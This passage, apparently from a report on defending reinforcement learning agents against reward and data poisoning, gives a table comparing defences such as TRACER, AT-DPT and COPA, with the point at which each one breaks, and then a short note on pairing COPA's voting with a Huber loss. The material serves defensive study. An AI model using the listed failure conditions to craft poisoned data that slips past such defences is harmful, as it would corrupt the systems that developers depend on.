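| TRACER | Offline | False records produce wider return distributions | Extra networks to train | Believable false rewards may not widen the distribution |
| Worst-case planning | Small problems with known transitions | The attacker makes the smallest sufficient change | Up to the assumed margin | A larger margin, or a deliberately broken tie |
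| Online choice of margin | Repeated rounds of such problems | The attack method is known and true returns arrive later | Poor choices while learning | An unknown attack method |
| AT-DPT | In-context learning | Practice tasks and attacks resemble the real ones | Regret of 13.0 instead of 11.5, or 21.3 instead of 12.1 with adaptive training | Adaptive attacks, if training used only fixed ones |
| *COPA* | Offline, with a limited set of actions | The attacker alters few trajectories | Each policy sees a small part of the data | More altered trajectories than the vote can absorb |

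Developers can combine some of these methods. For example, they can train *COPA*'s policies with a Huber loss, because its voting guarantee does not depend on how each policy learns. The loss would limit the damage within each poisoned partition, and voting would still limit how many of those partitions could affect the final choice.
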